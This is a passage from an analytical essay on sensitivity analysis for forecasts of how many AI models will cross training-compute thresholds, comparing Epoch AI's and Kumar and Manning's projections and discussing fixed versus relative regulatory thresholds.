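The forecaster fixes every input except X_i, measures how much the output still varies, and averages the result over all settings of the other inputs.

In the threshold example, let Y be 1 if the largest run passes 10^28 FLOP and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose investment and duration each have an even chance of tripling, independently. The run passes only if both triple, which has a probability of 1/4, so Var(Y) is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The probability of passing is 1/2 if investment triples and zero otherwise. These two probabilities have a variance of 1/16, so the first-order index of investment is 1/3. Duration has the same index, and the remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction. Each input therefore has a total index of 2/3, although the one-at-a-time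 test gave both zero.

The H100 example has a milder interaction if the forecaster measures its output in FLOP rather than the logarithm of FLOP. The first-order indices are then about 52% for utilisation and 19% for each of the other two inputs, leaving 10% for interactions.

The first-order index is suited to finding the input most worth researching, because it gives the share of the variance that a forecaster can expect to remove by learning an input's true value. Learning the value can still increase the uncertainty in a particular case. If the forecaster in the threshold example learns that investment has tripled, the chance of passing rises from a quarter to a half, which makes the answer more uncertain. Saltelli (2002), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment*, points out that ranking research by this index assumes that all inputs are equally easy to determine. A forecaster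 might sensibly study a less important input if its data are easier to get.

The total index is the right one for deciding which inputs to fix. *What about totals?* (Plischke and Borgonovo, 2013) describes it as necessary and sufficient for telling whether the output depends on an input at all. A first-order index of zero isn't enough to justify fixing an input. In Saltelli's example, a model with twelve uncertain inputs predicts the radiation dose from buried nuclear waste, and one input has a first-order index of zero but a total index of 0.49. Fixing it because of its first-order index would remove an input involved in about half of the variance.

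In *Assessing the predictive impact of factor fixing with an adaptive uncertainty-based approach*, Wang, Guillaume and colleagues note that environmental modelers commonly assume, without checking, that fixing inputs at constant values has a negligible effect on predictions. Wang and colleagues propose setting a maximum acceptable error first, then finding which groups of inputs can be fixed without exceeding it.

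Estimating both indices for n inputs usually takes N × (n + 2) runs of the model, where N is often in the hundreds or thousands. With six inputs and N = 1,000, that is 8,000 runs. That many runs is practical for a compute forecast, which is simple arithmetic, but may not be for a model that takes hours to run.

In 1991, Max Morris devised a screening method for slow models that needs fewer model runs. It changes one input at a time, but from many randomly chosen starting points. An input matters if its average effect, ignoring sign, is large. If its effect varies a lot between starting points, the input either interacts with other inputs or has a nonlinear effect. In the threshold example, tripling investment changes Y by 0 from one starting point and by 1 from the other, so screening would detect both the influence and the interaction.

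### Percentages of almost nothing

Forecasters often report the effect on a model count as a percentage, as Epoch AI does in its one-at-a-time test. Percentages work badly when the starting count is close to zero. In the worked example of Kumar and Manning's method, doubling total compute adds about 3.5 models to the count at any threshold below the original largest run. At 10^26 FLOP, the count rises from 15 to 18.4, an increase of 23%. At 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, just below that run, it rises from 0.26 to 3.7, an increase of about 1,350%.

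The number of extra models to examine is the same in both cases, but the percentages differ by a factor of nearly 60. If the threshold is above the largest run, the starting count is zero and the percentage change is undefined. An input can therefore seem to lose importance from one year to the next only because the count it affects has grown. Reporting the change in the number of models alongside the percentage avoids this.

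### Inputs that move together

The variance formula requires independent inputs. If two of them tend to move together, the formula needs an extra term:

**Var(ln X + ln Z) = Var(ln X) + Var(ln Z) + 2 Cov(ln X, ln Z)**

X and Z are any two inputs, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance term depends on both inputs, so there is no longer a unique way to divide the variance among the inputs.

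In the H100 example, the faster 8-bit format may come with lower utilisation. If the correlation between peak speed and utilisation is −0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the 80% interval narrows from a factor of 4.4 to 3.3. Learning the peak speed then removes only 1.5% of the variance, because a faster format probably means lower utilisation, which leaves the achieved speed nearly as uncertain as before. If the forecaster already knows utilisation, learning the peak speed removes another 26% of the original variance. The value of researching an input therefore depends on what the forecaster has already learned.

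Shapley effects deal with this by averaging an input's contribution over every order in which a forecaster could learn the inputs. By this measure, utilisation accounts for 52% of the variance in this example, chip cost for 34% and peak speed for 14%. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) recommends them for deciding which correlated inputs to hold constant, because an input with an effect near zero makes no significant contribution through either interactions or correlations.

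Correlation can also change which input ranks first. In a version of the nuclear waste model with correlated inputs that Saltelli describes, the input that had ranked first drops to third, and its first-order index falls from 0.18 to about 0.03. Compute forecasts probably have correlated inputs too. Epoch AI suggests that heavy investment could speed up hardware improvement, and that faster improvement could shorten training runs, but its projection includes neither link. The first link would widen the true interval for the largest run, and the second would narrow it.

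### In defense of one-at-a-time tests

One-at-a-time tests remain popular partly because they take little work. Six inputs need only 13 runs, one with central values and two for each input. In a compute forecast, the forecaster saves more work by choosing only a low and a high value for each input instead of a full probability distribution. A detailed distribution would be mostly guesswork for inputs with little evidence, such as the future number of models near the largest run.

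Tests that change one input at a time are easy to read because any change in the output must come from that input. Readers can also check the result with a calculator. A variance share of 56% is harder to check and to picture.

One-at-a-time tests also suit scenarios. A policymaker may ask how many models would pass a threshold if investment stopped growing and everything else continued as expected. Changing only investment growth answers that question without an estimate of how likely the slowdown is. A variance-based index requires such probabilities, and Epoch AI gives none for its three scenarios.

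Forecasters can recover much of what these tests miss with little extra work. They can repeat the test from low, central and high starting points, or raise the inputs in pairs. Six inputs make only 15 pairs, and testing them would have revealed the crossing at 10^28 FLOP. Forecasters who have already run a Monte Carlo simulation can also plot its outputs against each input without running the model again. Saltelli and colleagues found that researchers in medicine and economics often ran such a simulation and published a tornado chart beside it, but never made those plots.

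## Which inputs move the projected counts most?

Epoch AI varied each of the six inputs to its projection one at a time and measured the effect on the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. In the early years, the number of models near the largest run has the biggest effect. By 2030 that input matters little, and the compute distribution and the total number of models per year matter most. Investment has a smaller effect, and hardware price-performance and run duration have very little.

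That order holds for one threshold. Kumar and Manning changed their assumptions one at a time in the appendices of *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* and reported the results at three thresholds. The assumption that matters most at 10^25 FLOP in 2028 has almost no effect at 10^27.

### Six inputs, one threshold

Epoch AI wanted to check how robust its projection was and find the inputs that deserved more careful work. It measured each input's effect as a percentage change in the count.

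Epoch AI used the conservative and aggressive values as the low and high values for the three scenario inputs, and the 10th and 90th percentiles for price-performance and run duration. The compute distribution is a histogram with no obvious low or high value, so Epoch AI used the histograms for 2017 and 2010, which had very different shapes.

| Input | Values compared | Effect on the count above 10^26 FLOP |
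|---|---|---|
| Models near the largest run | 3 and 56 in 2030 | largest at first, minor by 2030 |
| Compute distribution | shapes of 2017 and 2010 | large throughout |
| Total models per year | 68 and 310 in 2030 | large, and growing over time |
| Investment | $30 billion and $1 trillion in 2030 | significant but smaller |
| Hardware price-performance | 10th and 90th percentiles | very small |
| Run duration | 10th and 90th percentiles | very small |

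The table has no percentages because Epoch AI plotted them in a chart and described only their order in the text. Epoch AI quantifies only the effect of the compute distribution, where the choice of year can change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two. It doesn't specify whether the tested count is annual or cumulative. A cumulative count would respond more slowly because it still includes models from earlier years.

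### How 10^26 FLOP falls behind the frontier

The changes over time come from the growth of the largest run. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, a $3 billion cluster performs about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP in a 100-day run at the start of 2025. With steady growth from there to the median scenario's 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030, a model of 10^26 FLOP quickly becomes small by comparison:

| Start of year | Largest run (FLOP) | 10^26 FLOP as a share of it |
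|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 19% |
| 2026 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 5% |
| 2027 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.6% |
| 2028 | 2.1 × 10^28 | 0.5% |
| 2029 | 7.3 × 10^28 | 0.14% |
| 2030 | 2.5 × 10^29 | 0.04% |

Changing only the assumed number of models near the largest run changes the projected annual count of models above 10^26 FLOP sixfold around the middle of 2025. A model counts as near the largest run if it uses at least 10% of that run's compute. The largest run reaches 10^27 FLOP around that time, so the models near it are the same models that exceed 10^26 FLOP. The conservative value is 3 models a year. The aggressive value is 18% of all notable models, which would be 18 of about 100 in 2025. That total of 100 is calculated by working back from 310 notable models in 2030 at 25% growth a year.

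By 2030 the number of models near the largest training run has less effect on the count, even though its range is much wider, from 3 to 56. Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP to be an average amount of training compute by then. If about half of that year's 162 models exceed it, the count is roughly 80, and only 11 of those models are near the largest run. Raising the 11 to 56 mostly enlarges models that were already above 10^26 FLOP, and enlarging those doesn't change the count.

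The size of the early effect calls for some caution because the staff forecast behind the 18% was itself a forecast of the count above 10^26 FLOP, with an average 90th percentile of 25 models by 2026. The effect therefore partly reflects what the staff already thought about the count, and a range based only on past data might have given a smaller one. The high value has some support in the data, since the number of models near the largest run rose quickly between 2019 and 2024.

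The total number of models affects the count more by 2030, for the same reason that the number near the frontier affects it less. In mid-2025, if the number near the largest run is held fixed, any models added to the year's total must use less than 10% of that run's compute, which puts them below 10^26 FLOP and out of the count. By 2030, many of the added models would exceed that threshold. The input's range also widens, from roughly 50 to 100 models in 2025 to between 68 and 310 in 2030.

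The compute distribution determines how quickly the number of models rises as compute falls below the frontier. If 10^26 FLOP is 1% of the largest run, the count depends on how many of the year's models used between 1% and 100% of that run's compute.

The comparison between 2017 and 2010 is a harsher test than those of the other inputs, because Epoch AI chose those two years because they were unlike each other. The histograms for those years also contain few models. Extending the 18% growth trend back from 61 models in 2025 gives about 16 models in 2017 and 5 in 2010, and a histogram of five models can easily have an odd shape by chance.

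The comparison gives a reasonable idea of what might happen to an annual count, since a future year could be as unusual as a past one. For a cumulative count, it probably overstates the uncertainty because unusual years partly cancel out.

### Money, chips and time

The compute of the largest run is proportional to investment, price-performance and run duration, so the effects of these inputs in the test differ only because their ranges differ. Epoch AI puts the uncertainty in price-performance and duration at a factor of 3 to 10, and in investment at a factor of about 300 in 2030. However, the investment figures in its conservative and aggressive scenarios differ by only a factor of 33.

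Even with such a wide range, investment affects the counts less than the total number of models does. More investment makes models larger but doesn't increase their number. If half of the models in 2030 already exceed 10^26 FLOP, no amount of extra investment can more than double that year's count. Lower investment can reduce the count, but models far above the threshold stay above it.

A higher threshold would change this order. Epoch AI tested only 10^26 FLOP, but its published inputs are enough for a rough check at 10^29 FLOP in 2030:

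- **Median inputs.** The threshold is 40% of the largest run, so some of the 11 models near the frontier pass it.
- **Investment of $30 billion.** The largest run is only about 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP, and no model passes.
- **Investment of $1 trillion.** The largest run is about 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP. The threshold is now 8% of that, so at least 11 models pass.
- **Total number of models at 68 or 310.** If 11 models are near the largest run in both cases, the change affects only models that are too small to pass, and the count stays roughly where it was.

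At the 10^29 FLOP threshold, investment can determine whether the count is zero, and the total number of models hardly matters. Price-performance, which has little effect at 10^26 FLOP, also becomes important. If it were 60% below its median value, the largest run would only just reach 10^29 FLOP, and any lower value would leave the count at zero.

### Five variants at three thresholds

Kumar and Manning reran their forecast with different assumptions and each time reported the median cumulative count for 2028. The percentages in the table are changes from the baseline.

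| Assumption changed | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 165 | 81 | 27 |
| Slower compute growth (weighting 0.1) | 150 (−9%) | 64 (−21%) | 15 (−44%) |
| Faster compute growth (weighting 0.5) | 195 (+18%) | 101 (+25%) | 41 (+52%) |
| Larger share of compute for training | 221 (+34%) | 105 (+30%) | 40 (+48%) |
| Uniform distribution for L | 137 (−17%) | 68 (−16%) | 26 (−4%) |
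| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 (+118%) | 113 (+40%) | 26 (−4%) |

In the baseline, the higher of the two averaged growth rates has a weighting of 0.25. Lowering the weighting to 0.1 reduces the growth of AI compute from 4.1-fold to about 3.7-fold a year, and raising it to 0.5 increases growth to about 4.9-fold. After four years, the world's AI compute is 36% smaller than in the baseline with the lower weighting and 91% larger with the higher one.

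The three thresholds are at very different distances from the frontier. Each year, 14 to 16 models appear within a factor of ten of the largest run. The 27 models above 10^27 FLOP are less than two years' worth at that rate, so that threshold is still fairly close to the frontier in 2028. The 10^25 threshold is a hundred times lower.

Each row applies one change at all three thresholds, so readers can compare the numbers within a row without judging how likely that change is. Comparing different rows does require that judgment, because a k of 0.5 to 0.7 may be more or less likely than a growth weighting of 0.5.

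Along the rows, compute growth and the allocation exponent show opposite patterns. The percentage effect of growth increases towards the frontier, while the effect of k almost disappears:

| Difference in 2028 count | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| From slower to faster compute growth | 45 models | 37 models | 26 models |
| From baseline k to k of 0.5–0.7 | +194 models | +32 models | −1 model |

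Growth clearly matters more than the compute distribution at 10^27 FLOP, but the compute distribution matters about four times as much as growth at 10^25. Their effects are close at 10^26, and which is larger depends on the comparison. The growth test moves growth both up and down from the baseline, while the k test only lowers k. At 10^26, lowering k has a larger effect than faster growth alone, which adds 20 models.

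Growth adds 45 models at the 10^25 FLOP threshold and 26 at 10^27. Its percentage effect is smaller at 10^25 only because the baseline count is six times as large. For a regulator deciding how many staff to hire, growth adds more work at the lower threshold, but uncertainty about k could add far more than growth does at either one.

### Why the variants differ

A lower k moves compute from the biggest models to smaller ones, which need far less each, so having slightly fewer of the biggest models allows for many more smaller ones. In the earlier worked example, where the largest run uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 reduces the number of new models above 10^27 FLOP from 3.5 to 2.4 and raises the number above 10^25 FLOP from 26 to 55.

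The lower k also puts the median forecast at 359 models above 10^25 FLOP, outside the published 90% confidence interval, which has an upper bound of 306. The other variants in the table stay within the interval at that threshold, and all five do at 10^26. If such values of k are plausible, the published interval is too narrow at 10^25 FLOP.

Changing the distribution of L has a smaller effect. Switching to a uniform distribution lowers the counts at the two lower thresholds, as would happen if the switch raised the average L. A larger L makes the largest run bigger but leaves less compute for other models, and close to the frontier these two effects can cancel out. In the worked example, doubling L from 20% to 40% keeps the number of new models above 10^27 FLOP at 3.5 but cuts the number above 10^25 from 26 to 15.

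A larger training share and faster growth both increase the compute available for training. At 10^27 FLOP they have almost the same effect, adding 40 and 41 models respectively. At 10^25 FLOP the larger training share adds 56 models and faster growth adds 30. Timing probably explains much of this difference. A larger share can raise training compute from the first year of the forecast, whereas faster growth takes time to build up. Models from the early years can count towards the total at 10^25 FLOP, but hardly any of them reach 10^27.

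Correcting the misread 3.4-fold rate gives average growth of about 3.3-fold a year, which is slower than even the slow variant in the growth test. With that correction, the median count above 10^27 FLOP would probably be below 15, and the effect of growth near the frontier would look even larger.

Kumar and Manning also tested a milder change, with k between 0.7 and 0.9, but the paper prints identical results for this test and for another that changes something else. Two different changes are very unlikely to produce the same number in every cell, so one set of results was probably pasted in by mistake. The paper doesn't indicate which test the numbers belong to, so the comparison above omits this case.

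### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Projecting to a later date has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. At the baseline growth rate, 10^26 FLOP will be about as far below the frontier in late summer 2030 as 10^25 FLOP will be at the end of 2028. By that point in 2030, the count above 10^26 should depend much more on the compute distribution than on growth.

Epoch AI's test at 10^26 FLOP fits this. As the frontier moves away from that threshold, the total number of models and their spread across sizes become more important than the few models at the top. The match is only approximate, because Epoch AI can change the total number of models and the compute distribution separately, while a lower k in Kumar and Manning's forecast changes both.

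A ranking of the inputs applies only to a particular compute threshold and year. In Epoch AI's results for 2030, investment appears to matter less than the compute distribution at the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but not at 10^29 FLOP.

Regulators could avoid some of this by defining the threshold relative to the largest run, for example as one tenth of its compute. The threshold would then stay the same distance from the frontier every year, so compute growth would have no effect on the annual count in Kumar and Manning's method. In Epoch AI's projection, the annual count would equal one of the inputs, the number of models near the largest run, so changing any of the other five inputs would not affect it.

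## How far does a changed input move a count or a crossing date?

For a crossing date, the answer takes one division. Suppose the largest run grows by a factor of g every year, and then something makes it f times larger than expected and keeps it that way. Growth alone would have supplied the same factor f after a certain number of years, so the crossing date comes earlier by that many years:

**shift in crossing date = ln f ÷ ln g years**

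The shift in a crossing date does not depend on the size of the threshold. At growth of 4.6-fold a year, the rate behind Epoch AI's projection, tripling the size of the largest run brings every future crossing forward by 0.72 years, or nearly nine months.

| Growth of the largest run | 3 times larger | 10 times larger | 33 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |
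| 3.4-fold a year | 0.9 years | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 4.6-fold a year | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 5-fold a year | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |

The bottom row uses the growth rate for frontier language models since 2020 that Epoch AI gave in November 2026, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The 3.4-fold rate is the average pace of the median scenario from 2025 to 2030. The slowest rate matches recent growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. A given factor corresponds to more time when the frontier grows slowly, because growth takes longer to make up the difference.

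Epoch AI's scenarios offer a rough check on the rule. Investment in 2030 is 33 times higher in the aggressive scenario than in the conservative one, which the rule converts into a delay of 2.3 years. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario and 2029 in the conservative one. The match is partly luck, because two effects offset each other. Both scenarios start from similar clusters, so investment differs by less than a factor of 33 when the crossings happen, which shortens the delay, but the conservative scenario also grows more slowly, which lengthens it.

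The rule also applies to measurement error. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of estimating a model's training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data, in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. At 4.6-fold growth, switching methods moves a crossing date by less than three months.

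Estimates of how run duration moves a crossing date need to account for longer runs finishing later. Suppose a 100-day run would only just reach some threshold. A 300-day run could reach it on a cluster one third as fast, which would be ready about 263 days sooner if cluster speed grows 4.6-fold a year. But the run takes 200 days longer, so if the crossing is dated by when training ends, it comes only about two months earlier.

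### One-off changes and changes in growth

A change in the growth rate compounds, so it moves distant crossing dates much further than near ones. The time the largest run takes to grow from its present size C to a threshold T is ln(T/C) ÷ ln g, where g is the growth factor per unit of time.

Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and expected economic pressures to end that growth around 2027. If training time stopped growing today and nothing replaced its contribution, 5-fold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

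| Distance to the threshold | Largest run triples once | Growth falls from 5-fold to 3.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the largest run | 0.7 years earlier | 0.4 years later |
| 100 times | 0.7 years earlier | 0.8 years later |
| 1,000 times | 0.7 years earlier | 1.1 years later |

The slower path is behind by a factor of only 1.4 after one year and takes a little over three years to fall behind by a factor of three. A forecaster who tests "duration" should therefore specify whether the low value is a shorter run or slower growth in run length, since the input can rank quite differently in the two tests.

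Chip supply could cause a larger slowdown. Epoch AI argues that leading AI companies have been able to expand their compute faster than the world's total AI compute has grown because they started with a modest share of it. If that share becomes much larger, their growth will depend more on how many chips the world produces. If growth in the largest run's compute fell from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, a threshold 100 times above the present frontier would arrive about 2.2 years later. Offsetting that delay would take a one-off increase of about sevenfold in the largest run's compute.

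### A formula for the annual count

Kumar and Manning simulated their model counts, but the formulas in the earlier worked example follow from their published rule, A(m) = m^k, when the number of models is treated as continuous.

If the largest run uses C and takes a share L of the year's training compute, the total is C/L. Differentiating the rule shows that models with relative sizes between m and m + dm receive a fraction k × m^(k−1) dm of this total. Each of them uses mC. Dividing their combined compute by the compute of one model gives their number:

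**(k/L) × m^(k−2) dm**

Adding these up from the threshold, where m = T/C, to the largest run, where m = 1, gives the number of new models above the threshold in a year:

**N = (1/L) × ln(C/T), if k = 1**

**N = (k/(1 − k)) × (1/L) × ((C/T)^(1−k) − 1), if k is less than 1**

Suppose developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in a year and k = 1. Models within a factor of ten of the largest run then account for 90% of that compute whatever the value of L, but L determines how many such models there are.

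| | L = 10% | L = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 10^27 FLOP | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Compute for models within a factor of ten of it | 9 × 10^27 FLOP | 9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Number of those models | 23 | 5.8 |
| Their average size | 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

The average is always 39% of the largest run. (Kumar and Manning's paper has a toy example of its own for L, but the average sizes printed there are wrong.)

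With L = 15.8% and k = 1, the formula gives 14.6 models for each order of magnitude below the frontier, in line with the 14 to 16 in Kumar and Manning's simulations. The allocation exponent hardly affects that number, but it has a large effect further down:

| Threshold | New models a year, k = 1 | New models a year, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the largest run | 15 | 14 |
| A hundredth | 29 | 50 |
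| A thousandth | 44 | 141 |

With k = 0.6, the top order of magnitude gets 75% of the compute instead of 90%, but its models are smaller on average, so there are nearly as many of them. Each lower order of magnitude has more models than the one above it. This is why k mattered so much at 10^25 FLOP in the appendix tests and didn't matter at 10^27.

In Epoch AI's median scenario, all training together uses about five times as much compute as the largest run, so L is about 20%. With k = 1, that implies 11.5 models within a factor of ten of the largest run. Epoch AI independently projects 11 for 2030 by extrapolating past counts.

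The formula can also reproduce Kumar and Manning's main forecast fairly well. Take L = 15.8% and their growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, choose the size of the largest run in 2025 so that the cumulative count above 10^26 FLOP comes to 81 by the end of 2028, and see what follows at the other two thresholds:

| Cumulative models by the end of 2028 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
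| Published median | 165 | 81 | 27 |
| Formula, k = 1 | 155 | 81 (set to match) | 30 |
| Formula, k = 0.95 | 164 | 81 (set to match) | 28 |

For k = 1, the largest run in 2025 has to be about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a little low, since Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. Still, two formulas and three numbers reproduce most of the information in the simulation's medians. They can't reproduce its intervals, and they are unreliable very close to the frontier, where a smooth count can be close to zero even though there is always a largest run.

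When k = 1, the annual count rises by the same amount each year, ln g ÷ L, even though compute grows exponentially. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, each year adds about nine more new models than the year before. If k is well below 1, the count eventually grows exponentially too, and at k = 0.6 it approaches 1.8-fold growth a year. A regulator planning for the 2030s would face very different workloads in these two cases, even with identical forecasts for the largest run.

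### Tripling the run duration

Suppose every developer trains for three times as long on clusters of the same size, so that total training compute, C, triples while L and k stay the same. With k = 1, the count rises by ln 3 ÷ L, or about 7 models a year, at any threshold below the old frontier.

If total training compute is fixed, the longest run takes its extra compute from other training. The largest run still triples, but L also triples, from 15.8% to 47.4%.

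| Threshold, relative to the old largest run | Before | Total compute triples too | Total compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 14.6 | 21.5 (+48%) | 7.2 (−51%) |
| A hundredth | 29.1 | 36.1 (+24%) | 12.0 (−59%) |
| A thousandth | 43.7 | 50.7 (+16%) | 16.9 (−61%) |

A longer run can add about 7 models at the top threshold or remove about 7, depending on what the forecaster holds constant. The size of the largest run and the crossing date are the same either way. Very near the frontier, the count rises in both cases. For example, the count at a threshold of twice the old largest run goes from zero to at least one.

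The increase of 7 is hard to achieve with existing chips. Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of AI compute goes to training, so tripling training compute would take 120% of the total. Even if companies stopped serving customers and running experiments, total training compute could rise only 2.5-fold. The count at a tenth of the old frontier would then be 17.9, an increase of about 3. Total training compute has to double just to keep that count level while the largest run triples. A lower training share, which is probably more realistic for the world as a whole, leaves more room for training compute to grow.

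The formula works badly when one run grows faster than the total. Suppose one company triples its largest run using chips that would have served customers, and everyone else trains the models they had planned. The count at the lower thresholds shouldn't change, but the formula gives a fall from 14.6 to 9.4. It assumes that all models follow the same curve below the largest run, so it shrinks the other runs to fit the total. A forecaster testing a change that affects a single developer should adjust that one model by hand.

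Better price-performance is closer to the case in which total compute triples, because chipmakers sell the better chips to many developers. If everyone got three times as much compute per dollar and spending stayed the same, the count would rise by about 7 a year when k = 1. Whether a factor of three is a reasonable test depends on the plausible ranges for both inputs.

But the modest percentages in the table depend on k = 1. With k = 0.6 and total compute rising in proportion, tripling the largest run adds 13 models to the count for a threshold at a tenth of the old frontier, 33 at a hundredth and 83 at a thousandth. The last is a 59% increase, compared with 16% when k = 1. The increase never drops below 55%, however far the threshold falls behind the frontier. So the claim that duration and price-performance stop mattering once the frontier is far above the threshold depends on evidence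 that k is close to 1.

### Thresholds relative to the largest run

If a regulator sets the threshold at a fixed fraction of the largest run, C/T in the count formulas stays constant. Investment, price-performance, utilisation and duration therefore no longer affect the count. Only L and k still do, and k has almost no effect when the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. Heim and Koessler describe two versions of such a threshold, one tied to the largest model and one set an order of magnitude below it.

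Duration cancels out only if changing it does not change L. In the fixed-total case, tripling the duration cuts the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run from 14.6 to 4.9.

Kumar and Manning's median of 14 to 16 models a year at that threshold has a 90% interval of 6 to 35, a factor of almost six. If L were the only uncertain input and k were 1, L would be about 38% at the lower limit and about 7% at the upper limit. A relative threshold removes the growth in a regulator's workload, but the size of that workload remains uncertain.

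Erben and colleagues advise using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At the central estimate of L = 15.8%, any threshold between about 4% and 21% of the largest run would capture that many of a year's new models. But if L were 7%, a threshold of 10% would capture about 33 models, and if L were 38%, only 6. A regulator who wants 15 models could instead take the 15 largest, but developers would then lose one of the main attractions of a compute threshold, which is being sure before training whether their model will be included.

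A relative threshold also ties everyone's obligations to one company's decisions. If the leader triples its largest run and nobody else changes anything, a threshold set at one tenth of that run also triples, and the number of models above it falls from 14.6 to about 7.6. About half of the regulated models drop out although they are no less capable than before. An error in the leader's reported compute would also move the threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing compute-threshold rules provide no independent technical way to check such reports.

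The more basic objection is that danger may depend on absolute compute. Under a one-tenth threshold and 4.6-fold annual growth, a model trained with as much compute as today's largest would be exempt in 18 months. It would probably also be better than today's largest, because training methods improve. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, a model trained 18 months from now would match one trained today with 2.4 to 12 times as much compute. If today's largest models are dangerous enough to examine, there seems to be little reason to exempt that one.

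Heim and Koessler argue that cheaper chips don't change the risk posed by a model of a given size, because they don't change how capable it is. Cheaper chips do let more developers afford such a model, which raises the number of models to oversee and the cost of overseeing them. A regulator can raise the threshold to limit that cost, but only by accepting more risk. Article 51 of the EU AI Act tells the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when updating its threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that this wording reflects a misunderstanding.

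Regulators may still have reasons to let a threshold rise. They examine the largest models partly because nobody yet knows what those models can do. Once people have used models of a certain size for a few years, that uncertainty shrinks, and society may have built defenses against misuse. For these reasons, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) treats frontier AI as a category that changes over time, though it also notes that algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. The EU Act sets a fixed number, but it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, which Heim and Koessler read as a standard that shifts as models advance.

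The choice affects what a forecaster needs to know. If risk depends on absolute compute, the regulator needs a fixed threshold or even a falling one, and the count depends on everything that affects the size of the largest run. If risk depends mainly on being at the frontier, the forecaster needs to estimate L, and better forecasts of chips or run lengths would help only insofar as they reveal how developers divide the world's training compute.

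## How well are hardware price-performance and run duration known?

Hardware price-performance and run duration ranked last in Epoch AI's sensitivity test largely because it gave them much narrower ranges than investment, so their low rank is only as reliable as those ranges. Its assumptions imply a range spanning a factor of about ten for price-performance by 2030 and about three for run duration. Newer data suggest that chips are improving faster than Epoch AI's central estimate, while the few run lengths published in 2026 are well short of the nine months at the top of its range.

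### The parts of price-performance

Epoch AI calculates price-performance from five estimates: the H100's peak speed, utilisation and cost per chip, and two growth rates used to project forward from that starting point. The H100 came out in September 2022, but Epoch AI starts the growth in July 2023 because models trained on a new chip have appeared, on average, ten months after the chip. That leaves six and a half years of growth before the start of 2030.

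An uncertain growth rate matters more with every year that passes. The difference between 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold annual growth in chip performance is 23% after one year and a factor of 3.9 after six and a half. If each range is an 80% interval and the five estimates vary independently, their squared logarithms add up in the same way as in the earlier H100 example:

| Component | Range | High ÷ low at the start of 2030 | Squared logarithm |
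|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of an H100 | 990 to 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 2.0 | 0.48 |
| Utilisation | 20% to 60% | 3.0 | 1.21 |
| Cost per installed chip | $24,000 to $48,000 | 2.0 | 0.48 |
| Growth in chip performance | 1.3 to 1.6-fold a year | 3.9 | 1.82 |
| Growth in chip price | 1.0 to 1.2-fold a year | 3.3 | 1.40 |
| **Price-performance** | | **about 10** | **5.39** |

The square root of 5.39 is 2.32, and e^2.32 is about 10. Multiplying the five ratios together would give 150. In mid-2023, before the growth rates had any effect, the range was only 4.4, so most of the uncertainty about 2030 comes from how fast chips will improve and how much more they will cost.

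A factor of ten is probably a little too wide. New chips tend to cost more because they do more, so fast growth in performance probably comes with fast growth in price, and the two partly cancel. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the range narrows to a factor of about 7. Numerical precision also enters the calculation twice. The range for peak speed covers both 16-bit and 8-bit training, and the range for performance growth allows for a later move to 8-bit or 4-bit. A developer who was already training in 8-bit in 2023 can't gain by switching to it later.

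The low end of the chip cost looks doubtful too. In a 2026 study of chip sales, Epoch AI priced an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 for the card alone, while the projection allows for $24,000 with the server and network included. A buyer would have needed a very large discount to pay that little. But raising the low end to $30,000 leaves the overall range close to a factor of ten, because the cost of the first chip contributes little to the uncertainty by 2030.

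### How fast chips are improving

The projection's central growth rate, 1.3-fold a year, was in line with Epoch AI's earlier findings. In 2022, Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train most AI models) released between 2006 and 2021. Their speed per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic had doubled every 2.46 years, or grown 1.33-fold a year. The rate was about 1.4-fold a year for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used, and 1.26-fold for the best-value GPU of each month. Epoch AI considered a doubling time of less than two years implausible. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, found nearly the same rate for leading data-center chips. For that estimate, Epoch AI divided the inflation-adjusted price of a full eight-GPU server by eight.

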